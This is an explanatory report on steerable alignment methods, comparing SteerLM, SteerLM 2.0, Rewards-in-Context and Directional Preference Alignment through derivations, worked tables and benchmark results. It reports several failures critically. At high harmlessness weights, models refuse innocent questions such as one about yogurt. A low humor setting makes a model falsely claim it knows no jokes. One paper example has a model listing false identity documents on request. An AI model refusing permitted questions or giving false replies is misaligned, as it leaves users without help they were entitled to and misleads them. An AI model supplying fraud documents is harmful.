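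SteerLM's lead over RLHF is harder to interpret than its lead over SFT. The RLHF model learned from preferences in HH-RLHF, while SteerLM used the new HelpSteer ratings, so either the training method or the better data could explain the difference.

### SteerLM 2.0

Conditional fine-tuning makes each existing response more likely after its own label, but it doesn't test what the model writes when a user requests other values. Five attributes with five levels each allow 3,125 combinations, and each prompt has only a few responses, so the model has to generalize to nearly all the combinations a user could request. Wang and colleagues also warn that a model may perform worse on combinations that are rarer in HelpSteer2.

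*HelpSteer2* introduced SteerLM 2.0 because, according to Wang and colleagues, the original method did not explicitly enforce the requested values. A more favorable outside assessment, *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both* (2026), credits SteerLM with "excellent calibration" but says it requires labeled data and repeated fine-tuning. Both assessments could be right, since a model may follow its labels without any step that forces it to.

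SteerLM 2.0 first works out which responses a perfect model would give for a requested set of values a. Two expressions give the probability that a response y occurs and also has the ratings a:

P(y | x) P(a | x, y) = P(a | x) P(y | a, x)

Dividing by P(a | x) gives Bayes' rule:

P(y | a, x) = P(a | x, y) P(y | x) / P(a | x)

The denominator is the same for every response to the prompt, so the target is proportional to P(a | x, y) × P(y | x). An ordinary SFT model gives P(y | x), the probability of the response when no attribute values are specified. The reward model gives P(a | x, y), the probability that the response has the requested ratings.

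The reward model gives a single score for each attribute, such as 3.0 for helpfulness, so Wang and colleagues had to turn scores into probabilities. They divided the score by 4 to get r, a number between 0 and 1, and used a Beta distribution, a curve over that range, with parameters 24r and 24(1 − r). For a score of 3.0, the curve has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of about 0.35 points on the original scale. Most of the probability then goes to level 3, and most of the rest to levels 2 and 4. They chose 24 to fit the spread of ratings in the training data.

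Suppose a user asks for a blue-light summary with a helpfulness of 4 and a complexity of 2, and the model can give only three responses. The numbers are invented.

| Response | P(y given x), plain SFT | P(a given x and y) | Product | Target | Original SteerLM | Update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied sentence | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 2% | 10% | −0.23 |
| Plain summary | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.180 | 84% | 50% | +0.41 |
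| Technical summary | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.030 | 14% | 40% | −0.18 |

The original SteerLM model already avoids the copied sentence, but 40% of the time it gives the technical summary, which is probably too complex for the request. Under the target distribution, that summary would appear only 14% of the time.

Real prompts have far too many possible responses to list, so SteerLM 2.0 samples some from the original SteerLM model Q′. Each sample gets a weight

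w = P(a | x, y) P(y | x) / Q′(y | a, x)

The division corrects for the fact that Q′ produces some responses more often than others. The new model Q starts as a copy of Q′, and training moves it so as to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the target, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The gradient of this loss is approximately

−Σ (w′ᵢ − b′ᵢ) ∇ log Q(yᵢ | a, x)

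where w′ is the weight after scaling all the weights for a prompt to add up to 1, and b′ is the ratio Q/Q′ scaled in the same way. The last column of the table shows w′ − b′ at the start of training if Q′ produces each response once. A positive value raises the probability of a response and a negative value lowers it. The updates reach zero when Q gives the sampled responses the same relative probabilities as the target does. Unlike step 4 of the original method, this procedure directly penalizes a response that misses the requested values.

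SteerLM 2.0 is closer to RLHF than its predecessor was. The optimal policy under the RLHF objective is exactly the target above if the reward is log P(a | x, y) and the drift penalty is β = 1. Like RLHF, SteerLM 2.0 also needs fresh samples from the model. Wang and colleagues sampled ten responses to each of 20,000 prompts, trained on them, and repeated the process once with the improved model. Sampling and training remain separate steps, though. NVIDIA's developer guide, *SteerLM 2.0*, specifies a data file that stores three log-probabilities with each response, one for each term in the formula for w.

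### What SteerLM 2.0 achieved

Wang and colleagues compared the methods on Llama 3 70B. They fine-tuned on about 100,000 conversations, mostly written by strong language models. They measured helpfulness with MT Bench, AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena Hard, and correctness with TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model favors true answers over false ones. PPO is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF.

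| Llama 3 70B model | MT Bench | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SFT | 7.96 | 0.603 | 32.9 | 39.6 |
| Repeated DPO | 8.09 | 0.633 | 29.2 | 42.5 |
| PPO | 8.13 | 0.563 | 33.2 | 39.9 |
| Original SteerLM | 8.17 | 0.592 | 31.1 | 39.3 |
| SteerLM 2.0, first round | 8.24 | 0.591 | 31.1 | 38.8 |
| SteerLM 2.0, second round | 8.28 | 0.591 | 29.9 | 39.1 |

A newer version of GPT-4 judged MT Bench this time, so these scores aren't comparable with the earlier 7.54. SteerLM 2.0 had the best MT Bench score, but the researchers also used MT Bench to choose which saved version of a model to keep, which could have favored the methods that do well on it. On the other three measures, both versions of SteerLM scored slightly below plain SFT, though the differences on AlpacaEval and Arena Hard are mostly within the margin of error. Overall, SteerLM 2.0 may have made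 answers to multi-part requests a little better and left general performance about the same.

These benchmarks don't measure how closely SteerLM 2.0 follows requested attribute values, which was its purpose. Wang and colleagues trained it with a single set of requested values because they wanted good responses rather than a range of different ones. They didn't report whether it would match a request for a verbosity of 0 or a complexity of 4 more closely than the original model. The derivation gives a reason to expect better control, but the published results don't test this. Even a model that matched the target perfectly would inherit the reward model's mistakes.

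PPO and the repeated DPO used the same reward model but combined its scores into one number: 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence. The reward model's page, NVIDIA's *Llama3 70B SteerLM RM*, recommends also adding 0.55 × complexity and subtracting 0.4 × verbosity. As in ordinary RLHF, the developer's choice of formula fixes the trade-off between attributes for every user.

The same experiments give some support to the idea that labels help most when the data contain many poor answers. Adding labels raised the MT Bench score from 6.75 to 7.44 with Open Assistant's responses, which vary in quality, but only from 7.96 to 8.17 with the stronger synthetic data.

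### Default settings

Each version came with its own default values.

| Version | Highest level | Middle level (2) | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, scale 0–9 | Quality, helpfulness | None | Toxicity, humor, creativity, violence, inappropriateness |
| HelpSteer, scale 0–4 | Quality, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity | None | Toxicity, humor, creativity |
| SteerLM 2.0, scale 0–4 | Helpfulness, correctness, coherence | Complexity, verbosity | None |

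NVIDIA's page for a smaller released model, *Nemotron-3-8B-Chat-SteerLM* (2023), gives a default string with 18 entries. The string includes hate speech, which Dong and colleagues had left out, as well as "political_content" and "moral_judgement", and sets all three to 0.

Setting an attribute to its maximum doesn't guarantee that the model's answers will have it. NVIDIA's *Llama2-70B-SteerLM-Chat*, the page for the HelpSteer version, lists a default correctness of 4, the maximum, but MT Bench scores of 4.55 in mathematics and 4.75 in coding, compared with 9.7 in the humanities. The label can steer a model towards the kind of answer that raters marked as correct, but it can't give the model the ability to solve the problem. The first 13-billion-parameter model also scored low in mathematics, at 2.15, according to NVIDIA's *SteerLM Llama-2 13B*.

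The longer, more complex responses in HelpSteer2 changed the effect of the complexity and verbosity values. Wang and colleagues found that the middle values now gave better answers, so the defaults for both attributes fell from 4 to 2. The same verbosity value can therefore give answers of different lengths in different SteerLM models.

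## How do Rewards-in-Context and Directional Preference Alignment use a user's preferences?

SteerLM users have to choose a level for each attribute, and they can't always tell which combinations are possible. Two methods from early 2024 let users state preference weights instead. Rewards-in-Context (RiC) uses a formula to convert the weights into target scores, which are given to the language model. Directional Preference Alignment (DPA) gives the model the weights directly.

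### Reward scores in the prompt

The first stage of RiC works much like SteerLM's conditional fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues scored each response in an existing dataset with several reward models and wrote the scores after the prompt, with a short text marker before each one. They then trained the model to write the response, using ordinary SFT. They call this the offline stage because all the data exist before training starts.

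Yang and colleagues scored the responses with existing public reward models, including one each for harmlessness, helpfulness and humor, rather than collecting new human ratings. These models use different scales, so the researchers rescaled each reward to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the dataset. A harmlessness score of 1.5 then means 1.5 standard deviations above the average response. Few users would know which number to pick on this scale, so it makes sense for a formula to pick it for them.

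RiC writes the scores in the prompt to one decimal place, which allows many more values than SteerLM's whole numbers. Yang and colleagues suspect that having only a handful of discrete values makes it harder for a model to extrapolate to scores above those in its training data. *UC-MOA* (2025) raises the concern that RiC depends on how well a language model can interpret numbers. Its method replaces the numbers with symbolic tokens, each standing for a different way of weighing the rewards. When Yang and colleagues tested RiC's approach with a single reward, though, the responses scored higher as the score in the prompt rose, so the model could at least tell high numbers from low ones.

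### Extra training near the Pareto front

Most responses in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of conversations, have middling scores for harmlessness and helpfulness. Users will mostly want responses near the Pareto front, but the dataset has few of these. RiC's second stage, the online stage, adds more.

Yang and colleagues drew 20,000 prompts at random and gave each the maximum target score for every reward except one, which got a random target. The model from the offline stage wrote a response to each prompt, and the reward models scored the responses. After filtering, the researchers trained the model further on the new responses, labeled with their actual scores. SteerLM's bootstrapping step also labels new responses this way, but it requests combinations of values that already occur in the data, while RiC deliberately sets targets near or beyond the edge of the data.

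The filter discards a response only if it falls at or below a threshold on every reward. The threshold is the 70th percentile, or about 0.5 if the scores follow a bell curve. The filter would therefore keep a response that scores 1.2 for harmlessness and −1.0 for helpfulness but discard one that scores 0.4 for both, which some users would prefer. This may not matter much in practice, because Yang and colleagues still got most of the improvement when they ran the online stage without the filter.

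### From weights to target scores

Suppose a user gives harmlessness a weight of 0.8 and helpfulness a weight of 0.2. RiC has to convert these weights into scores to put in the prompt. Let z be a target expressed as a fraction of a reward's range, so that 0 is the lowest score and 1 the highest:

target score = lowest + z × (highest − lowest)

Yang and colleagues found that the simplest choice, a linear mapping that sets each z equal to its weight, gave worse results. This may be because two weights of 0.5 put both targets in the middle of their ranges, which means a roughly average response. A user who cares equally about harmlessness and helpfulness presumably wants a response that is better than average on both.

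Yang and colleagues instead chose the targets by solving a small optimization problem. With two rewards, it is to maximize

w₁z₁ + w₂z₂, subject to (z₁ᵖ + z₂ᵖ)^(1/p) ≤ 1

Without the constraint, the answer would always be the maximum for both rewards. The constraint represents the conflict between them, and p determines how severe that conflict is assumed to be. For p = 2, the allowed pairs of targets fill a quarter circle, so a target of 1 for one reward leaves 0 for the other. The best pair then lies on the circle in the same direction as the weights:

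zᵢ = wᵢ / √(w₁² + w₂²)

For weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the square root is about 0.825, which gives targets of about 0.97 and 0.24.

As p increases, the quarter circle bulges out towards a square. At p = ∞, the constraint allows both rewards to reach their maximum at once, so the exact solution does not depend on the weights and would give the user no control. Yang and colleagues therefore adjusted it so that, with N rewards, a reward gets its maximum if its weight w is at least 1/N, and otherwise z = N × w. For two rewards, a weight of 0.8 gives 1 and a weight of 0.2 gives 0.4.

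The table shows the three mappings for two pairs of weights. The target scores are based on each reward ranging from −4 to 4, which is approximately the range Yang and colleagues used.

| Mapping | Fractions for weights 0.8 and 0.2 | Target scores | Fractions for weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Target scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.80 and 0.20 | 2.4 and −2.4 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.0 and 0.0 |
| p = 2 | 0.97 and 0.24 | 3.8 and −2.1 | 0.71 and 0.71 | 1.7 and 1.7 |
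| p = ∞ | 1.00 and 0.40 | 4.0 and −0.8 | 1.00 and 1.00 | 4.0 and 4.0 |

The fronts for p = 2 and p = ∞ were very similar, and Yang and colleagues used p = ∞ in their main experiments because it is simpler. With p = ∞, if a user raises the weight of harmlessness from 0.5 to 1, the harmlessness target stays at its maximum and the helpfulness target falls. The responses therefore become more harmless only if the model has learned that less helpful responses tend to be more harmless.

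The mapping also uses the same ranges and the same p for every prompt, regardless of how much the two rewards conflict on that prompt.

### What Rewards-in-Context achieved

Yang and colleagues tested RiC on Llama 2 7B and compared it with two methods based on reinforcement learning. Multi-objective RLHF trains a separate model for each set of weights, using the weighted sum of the rewards. Rewarded Soups trains one model for each reward, then averages the models' parameters in proportion to the user's weights. The researchers scored responses to 2,000 test prompts and plotted the average scores for each choice of weights.

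RiC achieved the best trade-offs between harmlessness and helpfulness and between humor and helpfulness. Multi-objective RLHF consistently beat Rewarded Soups. With equal weights on all three rewards, RiC gave the most balanced scores. It also worked with models of 1 and 3 billion parameters, although larger models generally did better.

RiC's lead was clearest in a second task, summarizing Reddit posts in one sentence. One reward measured whether the summary was faithful to the post, and another measured how much people would like it. The original Llama 2 model scored well on faithfulness, but SFT on human-preferred summaries made it less faithful. The two reinforcement learning methods started from the SFT model, whereas RiC started from the original one. Yang and colleagues think RiC did better because it kept the original model's strengths. If so, part of its lead comes from the starting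 point, and a version of RLHF that avoided the loss of faithfulness might have narrowed the gap.

In one of the paper's examples, a user wants help getting a job as a bank teller under a fake identity, and the model's answer changes with the weights. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model lists the false documents the user will need. With equal weights, it gives general advice on applying for jobs. With all the weight on harmlessness, it says it doesn't understand and asks the user to explain. Yang and colleagues warn that malicious users could set harmful targets, and recommend additional checks and filters.

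The last reply is harmless mostly because it is evasive. *Which Preferences to Train On?*, which used the same harmlessness reward model, found a similar problem with several training methods. When harmlessness had a high weight, models refused innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model gave these refusals high scores, while a different harmlessness model gave them low ones. A user who raises the harmlessness weight gets more of whatever the reward model scores highly, which may include needless refusals.

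### How much cheaper is it?

Yang and colleagues report that RiC needs only around 10% of the GPU-hours of multi-objective RLHF. The figures for the assistant task are:

| Method | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Multi-objective RLHF, five sets of weights | 1,477.1 |
| Rewarded Soups, two rewards | 622.7 |
| RiC, offline stage only | 54.0 |
| RiC, with one online round | 103.6 |
| RiC, with two online rounds | 153.2 |

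The 10% figure depends on the number of sets of weights. One RLHF run took about 295 GPU-hours, and RiC took about half that. RiC would therefore save a developer about half the computing time for one fixed trade-off and more than 95% for eleven.

The compute saved also depends on the dataset. *Which Preferences to Train On?* reports 20.12 GPU-hours for RiC and 101.94 for eleven runs of multi-objective RLHF, or about 9.3 per run, so RiC used about twice as many GPU-hours as one run. This is probably because the researchers used BeaverTails, which has 30,000 training prompts, while HH-RLHF has about 160,000. Reinforcement learning made one pass through the prompts, so it took less time on the smaller dataset, but RiC's offline stage had 20,000 training steps in both cases. RiC still needs much less compute when users need many different trade-offs, because it trains one model for all of them.

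### Preferences as directions

DPA represents a user's preference as a direction. Let r = ⟨r₁, r₂⟩ be a response's scores for helpfulness and verbosity, and let v = ⟨v₁, v₂⟩ be the user's weights. The reward is

v·r = v₁r₁ + v₂r₂

where v is a unit vector, meaning that v₁² + v₂² = 1. Fixing the length of v loses nothing, since doubling both weights would double every response's reward and leave the ranking the same. Unlike DPA's weights, RiC's can't be negative, so a developer who wanted a setting for brevity in RiC would need a reward that increases as responses get shorter.

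Suppose that two responses have the following scores out of 100. The scores are invented.

| Response | Helpfulness | Verbosity | Reward for v = ⟨0.8, −0.6⟩ | Reward for v = ⟨1, 0⟩ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter | 62 | 40 | 49.6 − 24 = **25.6** | 62 |
| Longer | 70 | 60 | 56 − 36 = 20 | **70** |

For a user with v = ⟨0.8, −0.6⟩, one extra point of verbosity cancels out 0.75 points of helpfulness. The longer response gains only 8 points of helpfulness for 20 points of verbosity, or 0.4 per point, so this user prefers the shorter one. A user with v = ⟨1, 0⟩ doesn't mind the length and prefers the longer response. The two responses tie at about v = ⟨0.93, −0.37⟩, where a point of verbosity cancels out 0.4 points of helpfulness.

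The two methods can interpret the same numbers differently. Rescaling weights of 0.8 and 0.2 to length 1 gives ⟨0.97, 0.24⟩, which are also the targets from RiC's p = 2 mapping. RiC would use them to request one score near the top of its range and another near the bottom. DPA would still treat them as weights, so the second score could be high if a response did well on both attributes.

The scores come from a reward model that Wang, Lin and colleagues trained on HelpSteer and UltraFeedback. The helpfulness score is based on the average of UltraFeedback's four GPT-4 ratings, and the verbosity score is based on HelpSteer's human ratings.

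### How DPA trains the model

DPA trains the model by rejection sampling. For each prompt and each of several directions v, the current model writes multiple responses. The reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the one with the highest v·r. The developer then uses ordinary fine-tuning to train the model to write that response when given the prompt, with v included as numbers in the system prompt. The developer can repeat the procedure with the improved model.

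If the two invented responses were the best available, DPA would keep the shorter one for ⟨0.8, −0.6⟩ and the longer one for ⟨1, 0⟩. The model would then be trained on the same question with two different answers, and only v would indicate which one to write. SteerLM trains on both good and poor responses, and gives the poor ones low labels. DPA keeps only the best response in each group, so it makes less use of poor data but doesn't have to rely on the model to distinguish good responses from bad ones.

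Wang, Lin and colleagues ran four rounds on Mistral-7B. In the later rounds, they sampled five directions for each prompt and 16 responses for each direction. The starting model had not learned to respond to v, so its responses would probably have varied little between directions. For the first round, they therefore trained a SteerLM model on half of UltraFeedback and used it to write 80 responses to each prompt from the other half, with a range of target scores. Selection depended only on the scores a response actually received, so it didn't matter if the response missed its target.

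Each round started from the original SFT model, and the researchers alternated between the two halves of the prompts so that the model writing the responses hadn't trained on the same prompts. They drew about 15% of the training data from original UltraFeedback responses to reduce forgetting. Each round took about 60 GPU-hours.

### The range of directions

The training directions ranged only from ⟨1, 0⟩, which gives verbosity no weight, to about ⟨0.71, −0.71⟩, which penalizes verbosity as much as it rewards helpfulness. Wang, Lin and colleagues left out positive verbosity weights because helpfulness and verbosity scores rise together, so training for helpfulness already makes responses longer.

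This restriction is reasonable for a model whose answers tend to be too long, but it means a student who wants a fuller explanation than the most helpful answer on average can't ask for one by giving verbosity a positive weight. It also excludes people who care more about brevity than helpfulness, such as the user in the earlier *Romeo and Juliet* example, whose weights of ⟨0.6, −0.8⟩ produced a one-sentence summary. That direction is only about 8 degrees outside DPA's training range, so the model might still respond sensibly to it, but the training doesn't ensure this.

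### Results on Mistral-7B

Wang, Lin and colleagues compared DPA with Zephyr-β, a version of Mistral-7B trained with DPO. Both models started from the same SFT model and used UltraFeedback. The researchers also trained a SteerLM model for comparison.

The first test used 2,000 prompts from UltraFeedback and the researchers' own reward model. After one round, DPA's front dominated the SFT, DPO and SteerLM models, meaning that for each of their results, some DPA setting gave higher helpfulness with lower verbosity. Each further round pushed the front outwards. Changing v moved the average scores along the front, so the model responded to the user's weights.

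However, the reward model used to score the test had also selected the responses that DPA trained on. The test shows that the training raised those scores, but not that people would find the answers better. The DPO model is at a disadvantage because it never trained on these scores.

The second test, AlpacaEval 2.0, has 805 prompts. GPT-4 Turbo compares the tested model's answer to each prompt with its own answer, and the score is the percentage of comparisons the tested model wins. DPA again did better than SteerLM but was only competitive with DPO. Wang, Lin and colleagues suggest that their reward model and GPT-4 Turbo judge answers differently, so a model that fits one closely won't necessarily do well with the other.

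AlpacaEval is also an odd test for a method that aims to serve different users, because it gives a single win rate based on one judge's preferences. Language-model judges also tend to prefer longer answers. If a DPA model loses some comparisons because it followed a request for brevity, it may be doing what the user wanted. The AlpacaEval results suggest that adding control didn't greatly reduce general quality. A better test of the control would have people with different preferences judge answers written for their own preference weights.

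### Targets that no response can meet

Wang, Lin and colleagues object to SteerLM mainly because a user can request an impossible combination of levels, as in the *Romeo and Juliet* example. Which combinations are possible depends on the prompt, and users can't look them up for their own question. For example, a helpfulness of 10 with a verbosity of 1 may be impossible for a summary of the play but possible for a yes-or-no question.

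This causes trouble because SteerLM's training data can't contain a response with the requested ratings if no such response to the prompt is possible. The model then has to extrapolate from other prompts and ratings, and it might write a longer summary than the user wanted, or a short and useless one. The same problem appears in Bayes' rule from the previous section, which divides by P(a | x). This probability is zero if no response to the prompt x can have the ratings a, so there is no correct behavior for the model to learn.

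SteerLM 2.0, which came out after Wang, Lin and colleagues wrote, reduces this problem in principle. It spreads probability around each predicted rating, so even a response whose predicted ratings differ from the requested ones has a small chance of receiving the requested ratings, and the formula gives more weight to the responses that come closest. But its developers didn't test how it handles difficult combinations.

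The objection is logically sound, but its practical importance is unclear. Wang, Lin and colleagues didn't measure how often users' targets are unreachable or what SteerLM does with them. Their comparison doesn't show whether the problem matters either, because DPA had four rounds of choosing the best response from a group and could have beaten SteerLM simply by learning from better responses. To set SteerLM's targets, they paired each of five verbosity levels with the highest helpfulness score found at that level in UltraFeedback. At least one response in the dataset had therefore reached each target, but the targets may have been unreachable for many of the test prompts.

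### Do the two methods avoid the problem?

DPA avoids impossible requests because some response always has the highest v·r. That response is the goal of training, but the trained model may not learn to write it. In each round, DPA can select only from the 16 responses that the current model writes for a prompt. If none of them is both short and helpful, the model learns to write responses that are longer or less helpful.

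The user is also less certain how long an answer will be. With v = ⟨0.8, −0.6⟩, the best answer might be one line for one question and a full page for another. People often want this, but someone who needs an answer to fit on a slide would rather set the length directly.

RiC is more exposed to the problem than its interface suggests. Its users also state weights, but RiC converts them into target scores for the model without checking whether any response to the prompt could achieve them. With equal weights, the p = ∞ mapping sets the target for each reward about 4 standard deviations above average. If scores follow a bell curve, only about 1 response in 30,000 would score that high on a given reward. Harmlessness and helpfulness also tend to conflict, so a response that met both targets would be almost impossible to find. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, the two reward models ranked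 responses to HH-RLHF prompts in the same order for only 26% of pairs, compared with the roughly 50% expected of unrelated rewards.

So RiC routinely requests unreachable scores and relies on the model to extrapolate in a useful direction. Yang and colleagues present this extrapolation to higher scores as a strength of the method. Their results partly support this, since the ambitious targets gave better fronts than the linear mapping, which requests only average scores when the weights are equal. The online stage probably helps, because the model responds to extreme targets and then trains on the accurately labeled results. But the extrapolation can still go wrong on some prompts when average scores are good, and nothing in RiC's training directly penalizes a response for missing its target.

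### Newer comparisons

Two studies from 2026 compared RiC with newer methods, and both found its results uneven. *Meta-Aligner* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used models from the Qwen3 family. Its own method uses a second network to predict suitable weights for each prompt during training, and feeds the weights into the language model's internal state instead of the prompt. RiC sometimes reached high scores, but its results were volatile, and raising an attribute's weight could lower that attribute's score.

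In their test of harmlessness against humor, RiC did remarkably well with a harmlessness weight of 0.5 or 0.6. At higher weights its results got worse, and at the highest weight it matched the new method on harmlessness but was far behind on humor. The p = ∞ mapping may explain part of this, if Xu and colleagues used it. Above a weight of 0.5, that mapping keeps the harmlessness target at its maximum and lowers only the humor target. If less humorous responses aren't any more harmless, the user loses humor without gaining harmlessness. The mapping would then be at fault, and a developer could change it without retraining the model.

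*Which Preferences to Train On?* provides a more detailed test, using the same Llama 2 7B model as Yang and colleagues and repeating each result five times. Its own method, MAESTRO, puts the user's weights in the prompt as percentages, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and uses reinforcement learning to maximize the weighted reward. During training, MAESTRO more often selects the weights for which the model currently does worst.

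The table gives two measures for the BeaverTails prompts, which are mostly about harmful topics. Hypervolume is the area of the score plot between a front and a fixed poor result, so larger is better. The worst weighted score is the lowest w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ a method got across the eleven sets of weights tested. Bone Soups refines Rewarded Soups, and Panacea is another method that trains a single adjustable model.

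| Method | Harmless–helpful: hypervolume | Harmless–helpful: worst weighted score | Humor–helpful: hypervolume | Humor–helpful: worst weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiC | 6.60 | 0.02 | 4.55 | −0.05 |
| Panacea | 7.72 | 0.32 | 4.46 | 0.20 |
| Rewarded Soups | 8.79 | 0.29 | 5.54 | 0.35 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 | 0.41 | 6.98 | 0.67 |
| MAESTRO | 10.59 | 0.76 | 8.87 | 1.08 |

RiC did worse than Rewarded Soups on both pairs, whereas Yang and colleagues found the opposite on HH-RLHF. Its worst weighted scores were the lowest of any method, so it would have served some users particularly badly. Results on the summary task were closer to the original finding, with a hypervolume of 1.32 for RiC and 0.92 for Rewarded Soups, although Bone Soups and MAESTRO both reached about 1.47.

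The same study rescored the harmlessness and helpfulness responses with reward models not used in training. MAESTRO still performed best, while RiC's Pareto front fell well inside those of the reinforcement learning methods. The paper attributes this to RiC learning to reproduce the scores of particular reward models, which makes it the method most dependent on them. This weakens the original evidence for RiC, because Yang and colleagues evaluated it with the same reward models that had labeled its training data.

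Both studies come from researchers promoting their own methods, who may have tuned those more carefully than RiC. Still, *Which Preferences to Train On?* kept RiC's main training settings, and the two studies used different language models. RiC's advantage over reinforcement learning was probably specific to the original experiments, but its ability to cover many trade-offs with one model seems real.

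Neither study included DPA, so the comparison with DPO and SteerLM remains the main evidence for it. MAESTRO's strong results are mildly encouraging for DPA's approach, since both methods give the model reward weights and train it to maximize the weighted reward. But DPA draws its training directions evenly from a fixed range, which may be a weakness. In experiments with fixed ways of drawing the weights, the one that worked best for harmlessness and helpfulness worked worst for humor and helpfulness. Wang, Lin and colleagues tested only helpfulness and verbosity, so a developer who added other attributes might have to choose the training directions again.

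## Does changing one setting change only that attribute?

When a user lowers the verbosity setting from 4 to 1, the answers should get shorter, and the difference should be large enough to notice. They should also stay as correct and helpful as before, because the user asked only for a change in length. A model can pass one of these three tests and fail the others.

A complete test would change each setting in turn and measure every attribute. For HelpSteer's five attributes, that means measuring 25 effects. Five are intended, such as the effect of the verbosity setting on length, and the other 20 are possible side effects. In their published demonstrations, Dong and colleagues and Wang and colleagues measured only intended effects.

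### Toxicity and humor

Dong and colleagues tested the toxicity setting on Anthropic's red-team dataset, a collection of conversations in which people tried to provoke a model into bad behavior. They randomly chose 100 conversations from those with the most inappropriate responses and gave SteerLM the opening prompt of each. They then used Google's Perspective API to score the answers for toxicity from 0 to 1.

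| Toxicity setting | Mean toxicity score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.063 |
| 3 | 0.086 |
| 6 | 0.096 |
| 9 | 0.104 |

The mean toxicity score rises with each step up in the setting. At 0, SteerLM scores about the same as ChatGPT 3.5, which scored 0.066 on the same prompts. The highest setting raises the mean by 64%, to 0.104, which is still near the bottom of the scale. More than half of the increase comes between settings 0 and 3, so equal steps in the setting don't produce equal increases in toxicity.

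A mean can also hide how individual answers changed. If 95 answers had stayed the same and five had jumped from 0.06 to 0.87, the mean would have risen by about as much as it did. A game developer who wants a consistently rude villain would need to know whether all the answers became slightly ruder or a few became vile.

The other settings may have limited toxicity. If Dong and colleagues left quality at its default of 9, they were requesting toxic answers of the highest quality. Open Assistant's guidelines counted politeness as part of quality, so the training data probably contained few answers that were both toxic and high-quality.

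Changing a toxicity setting can also affect how well a model writes. In *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback*, Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2024) trained the small model GPT-2 Large on its own outputs, labeled with phrases from "very toxic" to "nontoxic". When they requested nontoxic text and sampled 25 continuations of each prompt, the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation fell from 52% to 0.4%.

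They also checked for side effects. Perplexity, a measure of how hard another language model finds the text to predict, rose only from 11.3 to 12.3, and a measure of variety fell from 0.85 to 0.80. However, their training included a penalty for drifting away from the original model. They report that this penalty was important for avoiding a model that had low toxicity but wrote gibberish, a problem that a toxicity score alone wouldn't have revealed.

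For humor, Dong and colleagues give examples from two prompts and no measurements. Given the prompt "Tell me a joke", SteerLM produced one with humor set to 9, but answered "I don't know any jokes" at 6 or lower. Asked for a good way to spend a day, it gave a long list of activities at settings from 0 to 3. At 6 it added a joking reminder to brush your teeth, and at 9 it produced "By spending it with you, of course!"

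In the joke example, lowering the humor setting also changed helpfulness. A user who lowers humor to 6 probably wants a drier tone, but the model stopped doing the task. Its reply is also false, since the same model tells a joke when humor is set to 9. Dong and colleagues consider this behavior useful for chatbots that have to stay formal, and it might be, but it is still a side effect.

### Complexity and verbosity

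Wang and colleagues measured complexity with the Flesch–Kincaid grade level, which estimates the US school grade needed to read a text:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The complexity setting raised the average grade from 8.49 to 9.10, about as much as adding 1.6 words to every sentence would, and few readers would notice that. The formula gives about grade 6.6 for the simple gravity answer from the start of this report and about 9.8 for the two sentences that Wang and colleagues quote from the complex one. That gap is about five times the average effect.

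The readability formula misses hard ideas expressed in short words. "Mass" has one syllable, but understanding it can take a lot of physics, so the setting may have changed the difficulty of the ideas more than the change in grade indicates. Human ratings at each setting would have been a better test, because the raters would have used the same definition as the training labels.

The verbosity setting had a much larger effect, making answers 2.7 times as long, from 422 to 1,125 characters.

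But Wang and colleagues don't report whether the complex answers were also longer, or whether the short ones were less correct. Other settings may also have had some effect. The model's defaults include 4 for both complexity and verbosity, and with these defaults its MT Bench answers averaged reading grade 8.66 and 1,193 characters. The highest figures in the demonstrations were 9.10 and 1,125. If the demonstrations also went up to 4, either the prompts or the other settings must have been different. If it was the settings, they changed the reading grade by about 0.45, which is most of the change that the complexity setting itself produced.

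### Removing one attribute at a time

Wang and colleagues came closest to a full grid when they retrained the model with one attribute missing from the labels. They paired each attribute with an automatic measure: helpfulness with MT Bench, correctness with TruthfulQA, coherence with perplexity, complexity with reading grade, and verbosity with length. Lower perplexity is supposed to indicate a more coherent answer.

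The first row gives the full model's scores, and the other rows give changes from those scores. Bold marks the measure for the missing attribute.

| Attribute removed | MT Bench | TruthfulQA | Perplexity | Reading grade | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.54 | 0.561 | 2.88 | 8.66 | 1,193 |
| Helpfulness | **−0.37** | +0.014 | +0.19 | −0.09 | −107 |
| Correctness | −0.62 | **−0.014** | +0.14 | +0.33 | −17 |
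| Coherence | −0.41 | −0.023 | **+0.10** | −0.39 | −23 |
| Complexity | −0.42 | −0.024 | 0.00 | **−0.64** | −50 |
| Verbosity | −0.47 | −0.040 | +0.84 | −0.33 | **−171** |
| All five | −0.64 | −0.022 | +3.26 | −0.71 | −367 |

Wang and colleagues point out that removing an attribute worsens its own measure, as every bold figure shows, and conclude that SteerLM can use each attribute effectively. But if each label mainly controlled its own attribute, the bold figure should also be the largest change in its column among the single removals. This is true only for complexity and verbosity.

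Removing verbosity lowers the TruthfulQA score almost three times as much as removing correctness does. It also raises perplexity almost nine times as much as removing coherence does. Removing helpfulness lowers the score on MT Bench, the measure of helpfulness, less than removing any other attribute does.

One explanation is that the verbosity label makes the other labels easier to learn from. If long training answers tend to have higher correctness ratings, a model trained without a verbosity label partly learns to associate "correctness:4" with long answers. When length has its own label, the model can learn more about correctness from the correctness label. Removing the verbosity label would then weaken control over several attributes.

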